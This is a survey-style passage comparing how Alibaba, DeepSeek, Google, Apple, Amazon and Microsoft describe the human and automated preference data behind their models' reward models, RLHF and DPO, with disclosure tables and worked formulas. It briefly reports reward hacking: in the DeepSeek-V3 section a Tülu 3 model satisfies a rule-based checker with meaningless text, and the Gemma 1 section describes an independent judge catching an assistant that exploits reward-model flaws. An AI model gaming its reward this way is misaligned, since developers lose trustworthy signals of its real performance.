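*Cheems*, which covers a reward-model benchmark rather than a particular assistant, gives the clearest account of quality control in this group. Its 29 annotators all had bachelor's degrees and could use any tools to check facts. A system assigned them prompts based on their expertise and record.

Two annotators judged each prompt independently, with a required agreement rate of 90%. When they differed, they discussed the case and settled it by the written guidelines, not personal judgement. Cases they could not settle went to the data management teams and finally to the algorithm developers. Reviewers then checked the results. The team had tested this process for more than six months while producing preference data, before using it for the benchmark.

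Annotators could reach the 90% target by discussion, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measured how often its contractors agreed. In Coyne's terms, the Cheems annotators were extending the designers' judgement to new cases, and the procedure suits this well.

### Qwen, from scores to "minimal human annotation"

Alibaba's description of human labels has changed since its first Qwen report in 2023. In that report, the *Qwen Technical Report*, annotators scored answers under a standard guideline, and Alibaba used the scores to form pairs of answers. Alibaba used about 6,600 tags to choose a varied set of prompts and had Qwen models of several sizes write the answers.

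Alibaba trained the reward model in two stages, first on a very large set of comparisons and then on a better-annotated set built from Qwen's answers. The second stage raised the model's accuracy at predicting annotators' preferences on Alibaba's helpfulness test from 62.7% to 74.8%, but lowered it on Anthropic's from 76.5% to 74.0%. Accuracy was only 69.7% on answers that included some from Qwen models trained with RLHF. This fits Meta's argument for collecting new comparisons as a model changes, although the newer answers may also have been closer in quality and so harder to rank.

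By the time of the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's stated aim was alignment "with minimal human annotation". Annotators still refined topic tags that a program had extracted from a large collection of instructions, and they ranked several answers to each selected instruction, generated by Qwen models of different sizes. They also made sure the best answer met set criteria, so that it could serve as an SFT example.

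Qwen2's other training examples came from automated methods, which Alibaba used because annotators struggled with tasks that need expertise, care or patience:

- For mathematics, a model wrote many solutions to the same problem. Solutions that reached the known answer became the chosen ones and the others the rejected ones.
- For code, a model wrote solutions and tests, and running them sorted the good from the bad. Alibaba did the same for instructions with a checkable limit, such as a maximum length, by having a model write a program to check it.
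- For literary writing, Alibaba took good works from the public domain and had a model invent the instructions that might have produced them. This made SFT examples but no preference pairs.
- For safety and values, Alibaba compiled a list of principles, and models wrote answers that followed or broke them. This resembles Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

Alibaba then trained Qwen2 with DPO in two phases. The first used the prepared pairs. In the second, the model wrote several new answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. Human preferences influenced these on-policy pairs only through the reward model's training. Alibaba reports more than 500,000 SFT examples for Qwen2 but doesn't give the number of preference pairs or the share that people ranked.

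### What Qwen2.5's 150,000 pairs were

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of about 150,000 pairs for DPO. Alibaba used them for mathematics, code, instruction following and logical reasoning, where a right answer often exists but is hard for a reward model to recognise. The SFT model answered new prompts, and answers that passed checks such as running the code or matching a known result became the chosen ones, while those that failed became the rejected ones. The total therefore shouldn't be read as a count of human preferences. Alibaba says it also used human and automated review to make the data more reliable, but doesn't say how many pairs a person looked at.

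Human judgement probably played a larger part in the next stage, in which a reward model scored Qwen2.5's answers during reinforcement learning. Alibaba lists six criteria for labelling the reward model's data: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. The conciseness criterion was a way for annotators or AI judges to counter the preference for long answers during labelling, whereas Zhipu had adjusted the data afterwards. Alibaba does not rank the criteria, although a truthful answer can be harmful and a short one less helpful. OpenAI had found in 2022 that it needed to tell annotators which quality to prioritise.

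Prompts for the reward model came from public datasets and a harder private collection. The answers came from Qwen models after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, which would have kept part of the data close to on-policy. Alibaba created the pairs "through both human and automated labeling processes" and added the DPO pairs to them. It gives neither the total number of pairs nor the share with human labels. The reward model therefore learned from a mixture of people's preferences, AI judgements and the results of automatic checks, which no one outside Alibaba can separate using the available records.

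In reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 wrote eight answers to each prompt. Alibaba trained first on prompts whose answers received widely varying rewards, for the same reason that Zhipu dropped prompts whose answers received similar ones. Alibaba used only short prompts at this stage, even for the version of the model that could read very long documents, partly because of cost and partly because few reward models could judge answers about long texts. It found that training on short prompts still improved people's preference for the model's answers to long ones.

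### Where people appear in Qwen3

Alibaba built Qwen3 to answer with or without long reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) divides the training of the largest Qwen3 models into four stages. The first two taught the models to reason, using problems with reference answers or tests. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B to remove prompts whose answers were hard to check, and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, to write candidate solutions.

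This work used human annotators only when QwQ-32B kept failing to solve a problem. They judged whether its answers were correct, rather than comparing two acceptable answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning, used only 3,995 problems, each paired with an automatic check.

Alibaba still used human preferences to train Qwen3 in 2025, though not in its reasoning training. It used them in the later, more general reinforcement learning, where one of three types of reward came from a reward model trained on human preference data.

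Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the output probabilities of larger ones instead of using the four stages. This took a tenth of the computing and worked better in Alibaba's early tests. Human preferences could therefore influence the smaller models only through the larger ones.

### DeepSeek-V3: rules where possible

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the rewards used in training into two groups, one of which uses rules to check answers. For some mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known result. For LeetCode programming problems, a compiler ran the model's solutions against test cases. DeepSeek preferred these rewards because a model cannot easily manipulate them. Ai2's work on Tülu 3 suggests that this advantage has limits, because its model learned to satisfy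 a rule-based checker with meaningless text when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak.

A reward model evaluated responses to the other prompts. If a prompt had a known free-text answer, the model checked whether the response matched it. For prompts with no definite answer, such as requests for creative writing, it judged the response without a reference. DeepSeek trained the reward model from its own SFT version on preference data that included both the reward and the reasoning leading to it, to make the model harder to exploit.

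DeepSeek's description of this reward model does not say who made the judgements in the preference data. People may have compared the answers while a model wrote the reasoning, or a model may have done both. DeepSeek likely used models for some of this work, judging only by how expensive it would be to have annotators write reasoning for every judgement.

### DeepSeek-V4: the model as its own judge

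DeepSeek explained its choices more definitely in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. It still used simple checks and test cases for tasks with verifiable answers. For other tasks, it stopped using reward models that return a single number altogether, arguing that conventional RLHF needs extensive human annotation to train them.

A generative reward model replaced them, grading answers using rubrics that DeepSeek prepared for the training prompts. DeepSeek did not include the rubrics in the report.

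Unusually, the same model both answers prompts and grades answers, and DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to both roles together. To learn grading this way, the model needs a standard for a good judgement. DeepSeek does not describe this step, but the human annotations probably supplied the standard, much as Nvidia rewarded its judge for Nemotron 3 Nano when it matched recorded judgements.

DeepSeek reports that the method gave very robust scores and better performance "with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. A good argument for the design is that a separate reward model needs fresh labels as the assistant improves, while a judge that shares the assistant's abilities improves with it.

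The argument against it is that the model can make the same mistakes in both roles, so it may write something false and then accept it as true. It may also prefer its own style, as GPT-4 tends to. Rubrics reduce the danger only for the qualities they cover. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't compare it with a conventional reward model or with human judgements, so readers have to take the claims about robustness on trust.

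DeepSeek gives no number for "minimal" and does not specify whether people compared answers, scored them, graded them against rubrics or wrote the rubrics. Alibaba used the same word about Qwen2 two years earlier, also without a number, and the two companies may have meant very different quantities.

DeepSeek applied this training to separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, code and instruction following. It then trained one final model to imitate them, instead of using mixed reinforcement learning as it had for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. Any human judgements therefore reached the released models through the specialists.

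### The checklist applied

The table compares five of these accounts on the nine items that a full account of preference data would include. "Not stated" means that the developer left the item out of its description, though it may still have carried out the step or had the figures.

| Item | InternLM2 (2024) | ChatGLM (2024) | Qwen2 (2024) | Qwen2.5 (2024) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
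| Number of comparisons | Up to 2.4 million pairs | 221,866 | Not stated | About 150,000 pairs for DPO; not stated for the reward model | Not stated |
| Annotators | Professionals; number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay and location | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Instructions | Not stated | Criteria summarised | Not stated | Six criteria summarised | Rubrics mentioned, not shown |
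| Form of judgement | Chosen and rejected | Better of two answers | Ranking of several answers | Pairs; scale not stated | Not stated for people; the model grades against rubrics |
| Agreement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Models that wrote the answers | Own models from several stages, in the later rounds | Various chat models | Qwen models of several sizes | Qwen models from several stages | Not stated |
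| Data discarded | Not stated | Ties and cycles; share not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human share of labels | Not stated | All | Not stated | Not stated | "Minimal"; figure not stated |

ChatGLM is the only one of the five whose report shows both the size of the set and that people made all the judgements. InternLM2's total is more than ten times as large, but its report doesn't give the human share, so readers can't tell which developer collected more human labels.

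"Not used" requires a statement from the developer, and few exist. For V4, DeepSeek says it did not use reward models that return a single number. Alibaba says it did not use long prompts in Qwen2.5's reinforcement learning, and explains why. Neither company says it did without human judgements. DeepSeek comes closest with V4 but still reports some human annotations, and Alibaba trained a reward model on human preferences for Qwen3. DeepSeek-V3 is "not stated" because DeepSeek described preference data for its reward model without saying who or what made the judgements.

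## Google's Gemini and Gemma reports

Google sells access to its larger Gemini language models without releasing their weights (parameters), while anyone can download the smaller Gemma models. Because Google writes the reports on both families, comparing them is a reasonable test of whether releasing a model's weights leads a developer to disclose more about its preference data.

### Gemini 1.0

*Gemini* (2023) describes how Google collected human preferences for the first Gemini models. Google assembled prompts from vendors, licensed sources and synthetic data, then trained on answers written by experts or generated by a model, sometimes with human revision. Human raters then looked at several candidate answers to a prompt and gave either relative preferences or feedback on individual answers, judging qualities such as creativity, safety and factuality. Google trained a reward model on these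 judgments and used it for RLHF.

Google found that the usefulness of the feedback "greatly depends on the prompt selection and the sampling strategy", meaning how candidate answers are drawn from its models. This fits Ai2's later finding that pairs with new prompts helped while extra pairs from old prompts did not. But Google does not say which prompts or strategies worked best, or which models wrote the candidates. It also improved the reward model repeatedly, collecting more data as reinforcement learning pushed the assistant towards the limits of what the reward model could judge. Google does not give the number of these rounds, as Meta did for Llama 3.

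Google published one measurement of what preference training achieved. On tasks involving images, raters compared a version of a Gemini Pro model trained with SFT alone to a version trained with SFT and then RLHF. They had a clear but modest preference for the RLHF version, which led by 0.22 ± 0.06 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where 0 means no preference.

The report also says that Google's agreements with vendors require them to pay data workers "at least local living wage". For some data collection, Google considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity, and it limited the time raters spent each day on harmful images when testing the models. Google does not give the wage, the countries or the number of raters. The contract term also doesn't establish what workers received, and contractors who rated Gemini have given their own accounts of their pay.

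Google was already using AI models in this work in 2023. Its diagram of the process includes the phrase "human-AI feedback", but the text does not specify which feedback came from people and which from models. Google gives more detail about safety. It listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to cause them. A model then revised answers and chose between candidates according to versions of Google's content policy, a method loosely inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Google used the chosen answers as SFT examples. For the reward model, it separately collected safety comparisons, which it describes under the heading of human feedback.

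### From several pages to one sentence

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes its post-training data much more briefly. Google says the data consists of "carefully collected and vetted" instruction data plus "human preference and tool-use data", and that the same was true of Gemini 1.5. The passage gives no information about the raters, the qualities they judged or the sources of the prompts.

Google says it used "the model itself" to help with quality control in SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It also gave reinforcement learning more computing power, with a focus on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". The latter presumably come from generative reward models like those of Nvidia and DeepSeek, though Google doesn't explain the term. Human preference data therefore remained in use while other rewards grew, but the proportions are unknown.

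Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the LMArena leaderboard, enough to win about two-thirds of the votes between them. Google attributes the model's gains to a combination of data, computing power, algorithms and new capabilities, so the contribution of human labels can't be determined from the rating.

For most Gemini models, the public document is a model card, a short standard description of the model and its tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card repeats the report's wording almost exactly. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a model released in November 2025, lists "different types of instruction tuning data", reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data" among the post-training data. It drops the words "vetted" and "tool-use" and makes reinforcement learning data a separate category.

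Later cards often don't repeat even this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data and how Google processed them. The training-data entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) begins with the statement that the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind publishes Gemini cards often, and its *Model cards* page lists 16 with dates in 2026. Google's (2026) separate summary of Gemini's training data, dated July 2026, repeats the Gemini 3 Pro sentence word for word.

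That sentence is evidence that Google still counted human preferences among its post-training data in 2026. It doesn't give the number of comparisons or specify whether they came from paid raters under instructions or from users of the product. It also doesn't show how Google scored the reinforcement learning data, which might involve automatic checks, AI judges, or a reward model trained on human labels. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google 0 for data acquisition methods, for an answer that repeated the older version of the sentence.

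Changes in a model card's wording are also weak evidence, because Google may have kept vetting its data and dropped the word only to shorten the sentence.

### Gemma 1: human pairs and an AI rater

Google released the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in early 2024. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google "collected pairs of preferences from human raters" and trained a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula, "similarly to Gemini". The preference data were entirely in English. The section on post-training methods in the Gemini report does not name a formula, so the report on the open Gemma models adds a detail about the closed Gemini models.

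Google also used AI judges for two tasks other than labelling. To choose the mixture of SFT examples, Google had a test model and a baseline model answer the same prompts, shuffled the two answers, and had a larger model choose between them by reasoning step by step and following written criteria. During RLHF, a similar automatic rater helped Google tune the training settings and limit reward hacking. If the reward model's scores rise but an independent judge's ratings don't, the assistant has probably found a flaw in the reward model.

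According to Google, humans labeled the training data for Gemma's reward model, but Google used AI preferences to help decide which data and settings to keep. Counting the AI labels in the training set would not reveal this influence.

### Gemma 2: a reward model ten times the size

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes assistants with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google trained them with a new reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" (the model being trained). Taken literally, the reward model would have about 90 billion parameters for the 9-billion assistant and 270 billion for the 27-billion one. Google does not say whether it used one reward model for all three sizes.

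A large reward model adds no computation for users, because they download only the assistant. It can presumably also recognise mistakes that a small assistant would make and fail to notice. Google doesn't explain why it chose a large reward model or compare the new one with a smaller one. It says only that the new one was oriented more towards multi-turn conversations.

Google describes the data as "labelled English-only preference data" and, unlike in the earlier report, does not mention human raters. It still calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, so people probably made at least some of the labels. The prompts are better documented. Some came from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Google used the users' messages and discarded the answers.

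A larger model, the teacher, wrote most of the answers for SFT. Google also used distillation, the method by which Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. The penalty on the small model, or student, at one position in a text is

$$L = -\sum_x P_T(x)\,\log P_S(x)$$

where $P_T(x)$ and $P_S(x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $x$. Google states this formula for the pre-training of the two smaller models. In post-training it applied distillation to text that the student itself had written.

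Suppose a user asks for a diagnosis, and the answer could open with one of three words. The teacher model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The student's penalty is 0.89, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. A written example would have provided only the word its writer used.

As with Meta's Muse Glimmer, the student could learn the teacher's preferences this way. Google does not name the teacher in the post-training section. If it was a Gemini model, which would be a natural choice, Gemma 2's behaviour would partly reflect the preference data used to train Gemini as well as its own.

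### Gemma 3: three kinds of reward

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training as distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher followed by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used reward models trained on human feedback, along with verifiable rewards from running the model's code and from checking its mathematics against known answers.

Of the three objectives, only the reward models are based directly on human preferences. Google describes all three as part of a single phase of reinforcement learning and doesn't give their relative weight. It used them to improve helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability while limiting harmful answers.

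Google used "weight averaged" reward models. It trained several reward models and averaged their parameters into one, in the hope that their individual flaws would partly cancel out. Several reward models can learn from the same labels, so the number of labels Google had can't be inferred from its use of this technique.

Unlike the Gemma 2 report, the Gemma 3 report does not give the reward model's size relative to the assistant or the language of the preference data. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) states that the general reward model adapted from Gemma 3's post-training covered reasoning, instruction following and multilingual abilities. Either Google had added non-English preference data since Gemma 2, or its reward model had learned from English examples to judge responses in other languages.

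In March 2025 the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an Arena rating of 1338, against 1220 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. Gemma 3 also had a new base model and a different teacher model, so the improvement can't be credited to its preference data.

### Gemma 4: "similar" to its predecessor

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers models of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Google says it used a "similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The section on instruction tuning does not mention a reward model, raters or preference data.

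A reward model trained on human feedback probably remained, because Gemma 3 had one. But teaching a model to reason usually involves a lot of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as it did for Qwen3, so the balance may have shifted toward those rewards while the approach stayed "similar".

All four Gemma reports contain nearly the same sentence about including data that encourage attribution, hedging and refusals in order to reduce false statements. Google thus had room to repeat an established part of its recipe, but it did not repeat the description of its human raters.

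Google is more precise about the human preferences it uses to evaluate finished models, and none of the four reports gives a comparable figure for the preference data used in training. Raters compared answers from the first Gemma with those from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts and 400 safety prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma won 61.2% of the instruction-following comparisons and 63.5% of the safety comparisons, with ties split evenly. The Gemma 4 report gives Arena ratings with error margins, such as 1451 ± 8 for the largest model.

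### Did open weights bring more disclosure?

In 2024 Google disclosed a little more about how it trained Gemma than it had about Gemini, including the formula and the relative size of the reward model. The Gemini 1.0 report, which covered a closed model, gave more detail about how Google collected the preference data.

The table applies the checklist to each report's account of post-training. It leaves out four items that are missing from all five reports: the number of comparisons, agreement between raters, the models that wrote the compared answers, and the share of preference data discarded.

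| Item | Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | Human raters; number not stated | Human raters; number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay and location | At least a local living wage; location not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Instructions | Some qualities named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
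| Form of judgement | Relative preferences and feedback on single answers | Preferences between pairs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human share of labels | Not stated | All, for the reward model | Not stated | Human feedback for the reward model; share of all rewards not stated | Not stated |

By 2026, Google's training-data summaries no longer showed a difference between the two families' post-training data. Google uses the same sentence to describe this data in its summaries for Gemma 4 and Gemini. The two models are very unlikely to have had identical data, so the sentence is too general to distinguish one training programme from another.

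Outsiders can use Gemma's open weights to study how a finished model behaves, for example by measuring whether it tends toward long answers, but they cannot recover the preference comparisons used to train it. For the first Gemma, Google released the pretrained and fine-tuned models and code for running them, but not the reward model or its training data. Nvidia published both for Nemotron-4.

TranslateGemma comes closest to an exception. One of its reward models learned from human ratings of translations submitted between 2020 and 2023 to WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Google names the rating method, MQM, in which annotators mark individual errors in a translation, so other researchers can look up how the ratings were made. Annotators rated each translation on its own rather than comparing two. Google also used a more general reward model, for which it cites the Gemma 3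 report. That report describes the labels only as "human feedback data".

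## Apple, Amazon and Microsoft

Apple, Amazon and Microsoft have all published reports on language models they trained themselves. Apple describes its human comparisons in some detail, and Amazon does so in a few sentences. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned almost entirely from pairs labelled by automatic checks or another AI model. In 2026 a different Microsoft team combined human ratings with AI judges for MAI-Thinking-1.

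### Apple's graded preferences

Apple trains a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its devices and a larger one that runs on its servers. Both power features such as summarising and rewriting text. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the first versions in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*.

Apple's annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and marked the strength of their preference on the scale Meta had used for Llama 2, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". They also graded each answer on instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Another passage of the report lists instruction following, safety, factuality and presentation, so the exact questions are unclear. The grades guided the comparison, and Apple kept them for training. Apple says it emphasised its own values and standards to annotators.

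Apple's reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with what the report calls a soft label. The usual penalty treats the recorded choice as certain, so it keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, even when the annotator saw almost no difference. A soft label replaces that certainty with a target probability $t$, which is higher for stronger preferences. The standard penalty of this kind is

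$$L = -t\log P - (1-t)\log(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the probability the reward model gives to the recorded choice. The penalty is lowest when $P$ equals $t$. Take invented targets of 0.9 for "significantly better" and 0.6 for "negligibly better". The best reward gap is then about 2.2 for a significant preference and 0.4 for a negligible one. Suppose the reward model currently puts one goldfish poem 1 point ahead of the other, which makes $P$ 0.73. Training widens the gap if the annotator found that poem significantly better, and narrows it if she found the difference negligible.

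Llama 2's formula could widen the gap between two answers' scores but not narrow it. Apple found that its own method worked better. When training Llama 3, Meta discarded weak preferences, while Apple treats them as evidence that two answers are about equally good.

Apple uses the separate grades as a regularisation term in training, an extra penalty that discourages the reward model from fitting chance patterns in the comparisons. Apple says this improved the reward model's accuracy.

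### The model committee

Apple collected its comparisons in batches. For each batch, it assembled a "model committee" of the best models from earlier rounds and its most promising recent models, which it had trained with SFT, rejection sampling, DPO or reinforcement learning. Annotators compared answers from this committee. Apple then updated the reward model, trained new models with each of these methods, and chose a new committee for the next batch.

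This kept the data close to on-policy and exposed the reward model to the response patterns that each training method produces. Gunter and colleagues call it one of the most important lessons of their work.

Apple also used the committee for rejection sampling, drawing several answers to each prompt from every member. It used the whole committee rather than the single best model as the teacher because the members had different strengths. Those trained by DPO or reinforcement learning were better at reasoning, and those trained by rejection sampling were better at writing and following instructions.

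The on-device model learned from more than a million of these answers. Apple found that small models improved greatly with more prompts, whereas for large models data quality mattered much more than quantity. Annotators' preferences influenced the on-device model only through the reward model's choices.

### Where Apple's graders disagree

Apple (2025) describes the next generation of Apple's models, which also handle images. Apple collected "a large volume" of preference data on text and images to train the reward model, but gives no figure. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored answers to general prompts, with or without images. For mathematics problems, and for science problems with images, a program checked the answer instead. Apple's training system can also use scores from an AI judge, but the recipe did not use them for any of its four kinds of prompt.

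Apple also measured agreement between graders, which few recent reports do. In random samples of the preference data, graders differed on about 20–30% of items, mostly where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. That implies 70–80% agreement, in line with the 72.6% OpenAI reported in 2022. Graders who had trouble rating the answers' helpfulness also had trouble agreeing on which answer was better.

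Apple used this finding to choose prompts. It trained a separate reward model to predict how helpful each answer is, and checked whether the predictions matched the graders' labels. If the model predicts answer A is more helpful but the graders preferred answer B, the prompt gets a low "cohesion" score. Apple kept the prompts with the highest scores from each group of similar prompts.

Apple's new set of text prompts raised results by 4% on the Arena Hard test and 10% on the Agent Sandbox test compared with its previous set. People's overall satisfaction rose by 1.3–2.0%, depending on the locale. The gain in satisfaction probably better reflects what users would notice.

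The selection makes sense if the reward model is unreliable on contested prompts, since the assistant would otherwise learn from noise. As with Nvidia's filtering of HelpSteer2, though, some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, and the assistant gets less training on those prompts.

Apple's models support 16 languages. Apple sampled English and multilingual data in an 80:20 ratio for both SFT and RLHF, whereas about 5% of Meta's comparisons for Llama 3 were multilingual. In human evaluations, Apple's models after RLHF won 16 comparisons for every 9 they lost to the versions after SFT. Native speakers wrote hundreds of test prompts in each language because raters had found translated prompts unnatural. Apple adjusted GPT-4o's instructions until its verdicts matched people's well, then used it to judge some of these tests.

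Annotators also corrected the model's use of tools. They gave it a task, inspected each step, corrected any mistaken step and let the model continue from there. This produced a tree containing the successful attempt and the abandoned ones. Apple describes the successful attempt as SFT data. An abandoned step and its correction would also make a natural preference pair, but Apple doesn't say whether it used them that way.

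### Amazon's few sentences

Amazon announced its Nova models in December 2024. According to Amazon (2025), Nova Pro, Lite and Micro went through several stages repeatedly after pre-training. Amazon used SFT on pairs of instructions and example answers, some with images, and trained a reward model on "human preference data". Finally, the models learned from human preferences "via methods like" DPO and PPO, to align their behavior with those preferences in "both quality and responsibility".

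Amazon's reward model presumably supplied the scores for PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It may also have ranked answers to make pairs for DPO, as Alibaba's reward model did for Qwen2. If so, the DPO pairs would reflect human preferences only indirectly.

The passage makes clear that people supplied the reward model's data, which Google's report on Gemma 2 does not. It doesn't give the number of comparisons or describe the annotators or the form of their judgements. Amazon emphasised 15 languages in its pre-training data, but the passage doesn't say which of them the preference data included.

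### Phi-4: a million pairs, few of them from people

Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained largely on synthetic text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT followed by two rounds of DPO. The first round used preference pairs generated by a method called pivotal token search, and the second used pairs judged by GPT-4o.

| Round of DPO | Kind of data | Pairs |
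| --- | --- | --- |
| Pivotal tokens | Multiple-choice questions | 132,859 |
| Pivotal tokens | Mathematics | 76,552 |
| Pivotal tokens | Python code | 16,080 |
| Pivotal tokens | Code in other languages | 21,806 |
| Pivotal tokens | Unknown facts and safety | 3,000 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Better on accuracy | 532,000 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Better overall | 266,000 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Unknown facts and safety | 43,842 |

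The first round totals 250,297 pairs and the second 841,842. These totals aren't directly comparable because a pivotal-token pair usually compares two single tokens, while a judged pair compares two whole answers.

### One pivotal token

A pivotal token sharply changes the chance that the finished answer will be correct. To estimate that chance at any point in an answer, Microsoft has the model complete the answer many times from there and checks how many of the results are correct. In an invented example, a model solving 3/x = 5/(x + 4) correctly writes "We should now cross-multiply, which gives x = 6". This attempt has eight tokens, and the chance of success before the first is 0.40.

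| Token | Chance of success after it |
| --- | --- |
| We | 0.41 |
| should | 0.42 |
| now | 0.44 |
| cross | 0.85 |
| -multiply | 0.86 |
| , which | 0.88 |
| gives | 0.93 |
| x = 6 | 1.00 |

The search avoids testing every token by splitting the answer in half and measuring how much the chance changes across each half. Say the threshold is 0.2. The last four tokens raise the chance by only 0.15, so the search skips them. The first four raise it by 0.45, so the search splits them again. "We should" adds 0.02, so the search drops it. "Now cross" adds 0.43, and a final split traces nearly all of that to "cross".

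Microsoft then builds a preference pair. The prompt is the original question followed by "We should now", and the chosen answer is the single token "cross". The rejected answer is another token that the model generated at the same point and that lowered its chance of success. Here that might be "multiply", which starts a plan to multiply both sides by one denominator and then the other, and has a 0.26 chance of success. If the model picks "cross" 30% of the time and "multiply" 70% of the time, its average chance of success is the 0.44 in the table, and DPO should shift it towards "cross".

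The report illustrates the idea with a real attempt by GPT-4o at a competition problem, estimating the chance of success at each point from 529 completions. The chance began at 0.31. It rose sharply when GPT-4o wrote "negative", although "product" was more likely there. Soon afterwards GPT-4o wrote "a", a token it would pick only 12% of the time, and the chance fell sharply.

That "a" shows why Microsoft does not use whole answers. If the attempt still ended correctly, ordinary DPO would treat all of it as the chosen answer and strongly encourage the "a", because DPO pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. The model would then learn a choice that hurts its performance. A pair that differs in one token avoids this problem.

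A pivotal token need not correct a mistake. In the report's mathematics example, multiplying by the denominators separately is as valid as cross-multiplying, but Phi-4 is more reliable when it cross-multiplies. The labels record which choices work better for the model, and people could hardly have supplied them by reading the answers, since they would have no reason to prefer either method.

The method works only where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, code and questions with known answers. Microsoft used only questions that the model got right between 20% and 80% of the time, because very easy and very hard ones contain few pivotal tokens. The search can also miss a pivotal token if a later one in the same segment cancels its effect.

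### GPT-4o's part in Phi-4

For the second round, Microsoft took prompts from public datasets and collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself. GPT-4o scored the answers on accuracy, style and detail. The chosen answer in each pair had either the higher accuracy score or the higher average score, depending on the part of the dataset.

The two rules can conflict. Suppose answer A scores 5 for accuracy, 2 for style and 2 for detail, while answer B scores 4, 5 and 5. A wins on accuracy, but B wins on the average, 4.7 to 3. If the same pair appeared in both parts of the dataset, DPO would receive opposite labels. Microsoft used twice as many accuracy pairs as overall pairs, which favours accuracy when the two conflict. But the accuracy labels are GPT-4o's opinion, not the result of a check. GPT-4o also rated some of its own answers, as the judge did in Ai2's Tülu 3 data.

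Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 with each round of DPO alone and with both.

| Test | SFT only | Pivotal tokens | GPT-4o's labels | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Arena Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

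Pivotal tokens helped most with reasoning. GPT-4o's labels helped most on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model also grades the answers. Tülu 3 had the same advantage on AlpacaEval. The DROP score fell steeply after the round that used GPT-4o's labels, though Abdin and colleagues think it understates the model's ability. They consider the low IFEval score a real weakness and attribute it to training data that focused on questions and reasoning.

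Human judgments entered Phi-4's preference training mainly through its safety data. For that data, Microsoft adapted existing preference datasets, including the one Anthropic released in 2022, and added datasets it generated itself. The categories that contain safety data make up about 4% of the 1.09 million preference pairs, and people are unlikely to have labelled all of that 4%.

### MAI-Thinking-1: human ratings as one reward among three

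Microsoft AI, a separate group in the company, took nearly the opposite approach with *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). It avoided training on the outputs of other companies' models because it considers intelligence acquired by imitation harder to steer and less robust. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding agents and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into a single model.

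Microsoft AI trained its helpfulness and safety specialist with three kinds of reward. A reward model supplied what the company calls the human preference signal. AI judges scored answers against instructions that staff could change without waiting for new human data and a retrained reward model. Programs checked requirements such as "use fewer than 10 words".

The reward model predicts an answer's quality score, where 5 is the best, and the reward is the probability of a 5. This favours answers that might be excellent over ones that are reliably good. For example, an answer with an even chance of a 5 or a 2 gets a reward of 0.5, while an answer certain to score 4 gets 0. Microsoft AI found this signal more stable than the alternatives it tried, and tested the reward model partly on answers from training that its annotators had rated.

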